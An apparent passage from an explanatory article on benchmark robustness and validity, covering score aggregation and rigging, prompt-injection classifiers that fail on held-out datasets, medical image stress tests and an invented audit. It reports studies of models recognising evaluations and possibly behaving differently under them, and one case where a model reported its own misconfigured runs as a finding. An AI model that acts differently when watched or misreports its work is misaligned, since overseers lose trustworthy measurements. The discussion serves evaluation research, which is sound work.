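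The human test also limits what we can conclude from the 86%. Four people tried each of the 136 original questions, and 90.8% of their answers were right, which is lower than the best models' accuracy on single tries. The benchmark shows that models are inconsistent on easy questions, but we can't tell whether people are more consistent because nobody asked them to answer four versions of each question four times.

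Grading had a smaller effect on these results. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer, and Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the failures and flagged only about 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct. It didn't review answers marked correct, so the check couldn't find grading errors that made models look more reliable. Refusals counted as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's family score by 4.4 points.

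The amount of reasoning a model does before answering mattered more. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 63.1% at its low setting to 80.5% at its high setting. On mathematical and rule-following questions it rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision questions it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Someone who tests the high setting and then deploys the low one to save money would get a much less consistent system than the one they tested.

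### Mean, worst condition and win rate

A benchmark with several conditions also needs a rule for combining their scores. It can use the mean, the score in the worst condition, or the win rate, which many leaderboards use. A model's win rate is the share of other models it beats in each condition, averaged over all conditions. Each rule can put a different model first, as in this invented comparison of accuracy under three changes.

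| Model | Noise | Blur | Rotation | Mean | Worst condition | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 91% | 50% | 77.3% | 50% | 67% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 72% | 84.0% | 72% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 80% | 33% |

A has the best win rate because it beats both rivals on noise and blur. The win rate ignores margins, so A's one-point lead over B on noise counts as much as B's 22-point lead on rotation. If A's scores on noise and blur were each two points lower, its mean would fall by only 1.3 points, but it would drop from first place to a tie for last on win rate. With 500 questions per condition, a two-point change in a score could easily be due to chance.

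Like other rankings, a win rate can't show whether any of the models is robust enough. Its main advantage is that it can combine results on different scales, such as accuracy and response time, without requiring anyone to decide how much of one is worth a given amount of the other.

A win rate is also hard to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in training to put a given model at the top. They used results for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and for 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. The table gives the median share of tasks a model would need. Under pairwise majority, the top model must do at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks.

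| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 54% |
| Median | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

A mean score is easier to rig than a mean win rate, which is the average share of other models that a model beats on each task. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a developer's model scores 60% on each while the leader scores 75%. The model is 150 points behind in total. If training on a task raises its score there to 100%, it gains 40 points per task and can catch up by training on four. Now suppose the benchmark uses win rates and has a large field, in which the model beats half of the others on every task and the leader beats 95%. The model is 450 points behind in total, and taking first place on a task gains it only 50, so it needs nine tasks to catch up.

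The calculation favours the developer, since it assumes that training on a task gives a perfect score and does not lower scores on other tasks. The medians also cover all the models, most of which were never close to the top, so a strong contender may need to train on only a few tasks to reach first place under any rule. In MMLU, 14% of the models could reach first place under the mean and 5% under the win rate by training on at most five subjects, but these figures are very uncertain because there were only 22 models.

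Win rates resist rigging but, like average ranks, they depend on which other models are in the comparison. HELM, a widely used set of language-model tests, originally used win rates because its tests had different metrics. Its Capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores in 2025, partly because of this dependence on other models and partly because win rates are sensitive to small differences in scores.

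Gordienko and colleagues didn't test ranking by the worst condition, but to take first place under that rule, a developer would have to train on every condition in which the model scores below the highest worst-condition score among its rivals. In the invented comparison that score is C's 80%, so A could take first place by training on rotated pictures alone. The worst-condition score also covers only groups that the benchmark has labelled separately. The failures that OODSelect found were inside a single test set, where no rule for combining conditions would have revealed them.

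## Checking a score against new conditions and real use

Even with accurate grades and a sensible rule for combining them, a robustness score describes only the conditions in the test. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score predicts a result outside the test. For example, an entrance exam has predictive validity if students with higher marks go on to do better in their courses. For a robustness score, it means that systems with higher scores keep more of their performance under changes that nobody used to build or tune the systems.

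If developers see how a system does under a new change and then adjust the system, the next score under that change is no longer a forecast. A score can also forecast one thing well and another badly. Scores on the original ImageNet test predicted how classifiers would rank on a rebuilt version of the test, but overstated their accuracy there by more than ten percentage points.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

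In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran this kind of check on classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Companies use such classifiers to catch jailbreaks, prompt injections and direct requests for harmful content before a chatbot or agent acts on them. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, then ran each prompt through a language model and trained a simple classifier to label the prompts from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

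The usual test for such a classifier is cross-validation. The researcher mixes all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Prompts from every dataset are therefore in both the training data and the test data. Fomin compared this with training on all the datasets except one and testing on the one left out, which required 17 classifiers after two related datasets were merged.

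The measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on left-out datasets, a gap of 8.4 points. The classifier therefore scored the harmless prompt higher in about 1 pair in 250 in the first test and about 1 in 11 in the second. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

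Part of this gap may come from combining the results of 17 classifiers, because a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same thing as a 0.7 from another. But accuracy within single datasets also fell. The table covers the six datasets that came with an official test set.

| Dataset | Main content | Accuracy after training on other prompts from it | Accuracy when left out of training | Difference in points |
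|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Business emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
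| SafeGuard | Attempts to manipulate the context, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The cause is probably a shortcut. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can label a prompt from any of these 11 by recognising its source. A separate classifier trained on the activations identified the right dataset at least 86% of the time. When Enron was left out of training, most of the remaining emails contained attacks, which may be why the classifier wrongly flagged 17% of ordinary business emails.

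Cross-validation scores also gave little idea of which attacks a classifier would miss. Two classifiers, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B, both scored above 0.99 in cross-validation. When InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, was left out of training, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of its attacks and the Qwen classifier caught none.

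Of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried, four changed how much each dataset, type of attack or class counted in training, and none of these four improved accuracy on left-out datasets. Training the classifier so that the source dataset couldn't be identified from its features gained 0.4 points on average, but results varied a lot between runs. Deleting 22 features that looked like shortcuts gained 0.7 points on the one model where Fomin tried it.

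The seventh remedy suggests why the others did so little. Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset and removed them. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one left-out dataset and fell by 34 on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset therefore also seem to contain some of the information that identifies an attack. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately and doesn't claim to have proved that this overlap causes the gap. Reweighting existing examples also can't add kinds of prompts that the training data lacks.

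Even the scores on left-out datasets may be too high. Some harmless prompts are in more than one dataset, so leaving one dataset out doesn't remove every copy. Fomin also chose which layer of each model to use partly by its accuracy on left-out datasets, which is a mild form of tuning on the test data.

Researchers should choose which data to leave out of training based on the claim they want to test. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests. When Fomin left one of them out of training at a time, average accuracy on them was 71.1%, but it fell to 44.6% when both were left out. Leaving out one dataset tests whether a classifier can handle a new collection of familiar attacks. Testing a claim about new types of attack requires leaving out a whole type, and testing a claim about attackers who adapt to the classifier requires an adaptive attack.

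### Stress tests on medical questions

Fomin could retrain the classifiers without one dataset, but outsiders can't do this with commercial models. They can remove or alter the information that a question is supposed to depend on. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more pictures, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. The researchers, all at Microsoft, tested six models and scored five kinds of change:

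1. They removed the picture from all the questions.
2. They removed it from 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without it.
3. They shuffled the answer options of those 175 questions.
4. They replaced one to four of the wrong options with options from other questions.
5. For 40 questions, they swapped the picture for one that made a different option correct.

The table gives GPT-5's results.

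| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Picture removed, NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Picture removed, JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Picture removed, questions that need it | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options shuffled, with picture | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Options shuffled, without picture | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced, with picture | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced, without picture | 37.7% | 20.0% |
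| Picture swapped | 83.3% | 51.7% |

Models with nearly the same score could differ a lot once the pictures were removed. On the JAMA questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.8% to 74.9% without pictures, while OpenAI's o3 fell only from 84.7% to 82.7%. It isn't obvious which result is better, because a small drop could mean that a model copes well with missing information or that it never made much use of the pictures.

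The 175 questions that need a picture help to separate these explanations. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, but four of the five models with reported results scored between 34% and 38% without the pictures. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which is what a doctor would want. Some of the other models' success may come from memory, since many of these questions are online. The results with replaced options support this. Many of the questions ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so without a picture the main clue is the set of options. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options, GPT-5's accuracy fell to the 20% expected from guessing, so the original combination of options must have been helping it find the answer.

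Two of the other results are weaker than the paper suggests. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score by 10 questions out of 175 when there was no picture, but with the picture, three of the five models gained a few points and the other two barely changed or lost slightly. This is poor evidence that trivial changes disrupt the models in normal use. In the swapped-picture test, a model that only remembered the original answers would have scored 0%, so GPT-5's 51.7% means it often used the new picture. The new pictures may also have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

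They also average the five tests into one robustness score, which is hard to interpret because the first two tests penalise opposite behaviours. A model counts as fragile in the first test if it loses accuracy without the picture, and in the second if it does better than chance without it.

To find out what the benchmarks measure, three board-certified clinicians rated them on ten features, such as how many steps of reasoning a question takes and whether someone could answer it from the text alone. The clinicians agreed fairly well. They judged that NEJM questions require both difficult reasoning and close reading of pictures, while JAMA questions require reasoning but most can be answered from the text alone. VQA-RAD, which asks about scans, depends on the pictures but requires little reasoning, and OmniMedVQA requires little of either. A high JAMA score is therefore weak evidence that a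 model can read a scan, even though each question comes with a picture.

GPT-5 beat the older GPT-4o by 14 points on the NEJM exam questions and 17 on the JAMA ones. But when both models wrote chest X-ray reports, a task closer to clinical work, GPT-4o did slightly better on a combined measure of clinical correctness (0.670 against 0.628, where higher is better). MedVERSA, a specialised medical model, scored 1.103. The exam scores did not predict which of the two general models would write better reports. These models are more than a year old, and nobody in the study used them on patients, so the results don't measure how current models would do on the actual task, but they are a reason to test them on it.

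### Epoch AI's own work as a test

A more direct check is to give models real work and grade it by the same standard as employees' work. Epoch AI does this with tasks its own staff perform, such as data analysis, graphic design and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results for six models in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results, and those scores were roughly equal. On the work tasks, however, Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%.

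The percentages are shares of a checklist, and no model met the full standard on any task. Summarizing an earlier round in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that work at the 65% level would be rejected or sent back if a person handed it in. They also warn that models may be meeting the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

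In the earlier round, in October, the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166. So the index predicted a near tie correctly for one pair of models and incorrectly for the next. Two pairs are too few to estimate how well it predicts in general, and the 17-point gap may be inaccurate because it comes from a small set of tasks graded by hand.

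An index can mislead by combining different abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits the index for the October pair. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A buyer who used the total to choose a model for software engineering would have chosen the wrong one.

The 17-point gap concerns ability in real use, of which robustness may be only a small part. Epoch's tasks are separate from the benchmark questions, not altered versions of them. They need other skills, such as judging which result matters or imitating a house style, which a model may lack under any conditions. To measure robustness, Epoch would have to give each model the same task under two conditions, such as with tidy files and with disordered ones, and compare the results.

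### When a model recognises a test

A benchmark can also differ from real work by being recognisable as a test. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its score may not reflect how it performs for ordinary users.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, including coding sessions and chats. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured performance. The researchers used a fifth of the records to choose questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

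The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 on the AUC measure that Fomin used, where guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and in each of three commercial families the newest model did better than the older ones. Chats made up 76% of the tests but 56% of the real use, which explains only a little of the scores, because a model that labelled every chat a test would score about 0.60.

Li and colleagues found a less obvious flaw in their own study. All the judging models tended to classify conversations with Claude as real use. The figures therefore depend partly on which models' conversations the researchers collected, and their correction removes only some of this effect. The public conversations may also differ from what a company's customers send.

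Models in the experiment were asked directly whether they were looking at a test, so the results can't show whether they would consider this unprompted or act any differently. The information does seem to be available to them without the question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models examined, a simple classifier could use the models' activations to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUC above 0.7.

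The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several studies. In one, reasoning models sometimes wrote that they were being tested, but this had little effect on their behaviour. Another found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In a third, researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, so such behaviour is at least possible. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

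A small calculation shows why the two questions need separate answers. Suppose a model is right with probability $a_1$ when it recognises a test and $a_0$ when it doesn't. It recognises a share $r_T$ of the test items as a test, and mistakes a share $r_U$ of real use for one. If the items are otherwise equally hard, the test overstates accuracy in use by

$$A_{\text{test}}-A_{\text{use}}=(r_T-r_U)(a_1-a_0)$$

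If the model identifies 90% of test items as tests, mistakes 10% of real use for tests, and is 8 percentage points more accurate on whatever it identifies as a test, the score overstates its accuracy in real use by 6.4 points. If identifying a test makes no difference to its accuracy, the score isn't biased in this way, even if the model identifies every test item. The score can also be too low, if the model responds less carefully to items it identifies as tests with nothing real at stake.

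If a model recognizes that it is being tested, its scores on the normal and altered items may change by about the same amount, which would leave the drop between them roughly right. Recognition would distort the drop if the alteration made the test more obvious, as a strange typo in every sentence might. Using natural changes and recent material from real use reduces this risk.

### An audit from start to finish

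The following audit uses invented data. A company sells a language model that reads customers' messages and sends each one to the right department. The company claims that version 4 loses at most 5 percentage points of accuracy when customers phrase or enter their messages differently. The developers tuned the model on typos and paraphrases.

**Choosing the change.** The auditor lists several changes that the claim covers but the developers never used, and picks one at random. In this case, customers dictate their messages by phone instead of typing them. Before running the test, the auditor writes down the change, the 5-point limit, the number of messages and the groups to report separately. Otherwise, an auditor could try ten changes and report only the worst, or a company could report only the best.

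To make the pairs, the auditor takes 400 typed messages that arrived after the developers had finished collecting training data. A different customer reads each one aloud, and ordinary speech-recognition software transcribes the recording. Two people check that the right department is still clear from each transcript. The system then sorts both versions of every message with the same settings.

| | Dictated version right | Dictated version wrong | Total |
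|---|---|---|---|
| Typed version right | 334 | 34 | 368 |
| Typed version wrong | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| Total | 344 | 56 | 400 |

Accuracy is 368/400, or 92%, on typed messages and 344/400, or 86%, on dictated ones. Of the *n* = 400 pairs, *b* = 34 were correct only when typed and *c* = 10 only when dictated, so accuracy drops by $\hat d=(34-10)/400=0.06$, or 6 percentage points.

To find the margin of error, count each lost pair as 1, each gained pair as −1 and every other pair as 0. The average of these numbers is the drop, 0.06. The average of their squares is 44/400, or 0.11, because both 1 and −1 have a square of 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing it by the number of pairs gives the standard error:

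$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n}-\hat d^{\,2}\right)}=\sqrt{\frac{0.11-0.0036}{400}}\approx 0.0163$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.2 points, either way, so it runs from 2.8 to 9.2 points. If the auditor ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from different messages, the margin would be 4.3 points. Pairing narrows the margin because most messages are easy or hard in both versions, so their difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

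Dictation almost certainly lowers accuracy. If it made no difference on average, each of the 44 changed pairs would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and a split at least as uneven as 34 to 10 would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 audits. It is less clear whether the company's claim is false, because the interval includes drops both smaller and larger than 5 points. If the true drop is 6 points, the auditor would need about 4,100 pairs to shrink the margin of error to one point, the distance between the estimate and the 5-point limit.

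**Comparing with an equally accurate system.** Next, the auditor runs a rival system that also gets 92% of the typed messages right. It gets 80% of the dictated ones right, a drop of 12 points compared with 6 for version 4. Only version 4 is right on 40 of the dictated messages, and only the rival is right on 16. Version 4 therefore leads by 6 points, plus or minus 3.6 by the same formula, so it has some effective robustness relative to this rival. Estimating its effective robustness relative to systems in general would require testing several rivals and fitting a line to their scores. Both 92% scores are also only estimates.

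**Reporting the worst group.** The auditor had decided in advance to compare customers whose first language is English with all others.

| First language | Pairs | Typed | Dictated | Lost | Gained | Drop in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 320 | 91.9% | 88.8% | 18 | 8 | 3.1 | 0.0 to 6.2 |
| Other | 80 | 92.5% | 75.0% | 16 | 2 | 17.5 | 7.8 to 27.2 |

For the smaller group, the whole interval is above the 5-point limit. Its lower end is still 6.5 points after the auditor widens it to account for checking two groups. A promise that no group loses more than 5 points is therefore very probably false, even though the result for all customers together is inconclusive. With 20 groups, the worst would look bad partly by chance, so the auditor would need a wider margin or a second sample. The interval also assumes that the pairs are independent. If four people had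 recorded all 80 messages, one poor microphone could account for much of the drop.

The audit doesn't show which part of the system is at fault. The speech-recognition software may transcribe some speakers so badly that no program could recover the message, although the check on the transcripts makes this less likely. Rerunning the system on the same words, typed correctly, would separate transcription errors from other effects, such as missing punctuation. The result also applies only to this version of the system, this speech-recognition software and these kinds of message, so it gives no estimate for messages in another language or for customers who deliberately try to get a message sent to the wrong department.

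**Checking the forecast.** The overall figure of 86% depends on the mix of customers in the test, 20% of whom had another first language. Suppose the company expects 35% among the people who will actually dictate. The forecast is then

$$0.65\times 88.8\%+0.35\times 75.0\%\approx 84\%$$

A month after launch, the company draws 400 dictated messages at random and has people decide where each should have gone. If the system was right on 83%, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, the forecast was good. If it was right on 70%, the test left out something about real use, such as background noise or messages that people would never have typed. The developers can then add dictated messages to the training data, but the next audit will need to test a kind of change that they haven't trained on.
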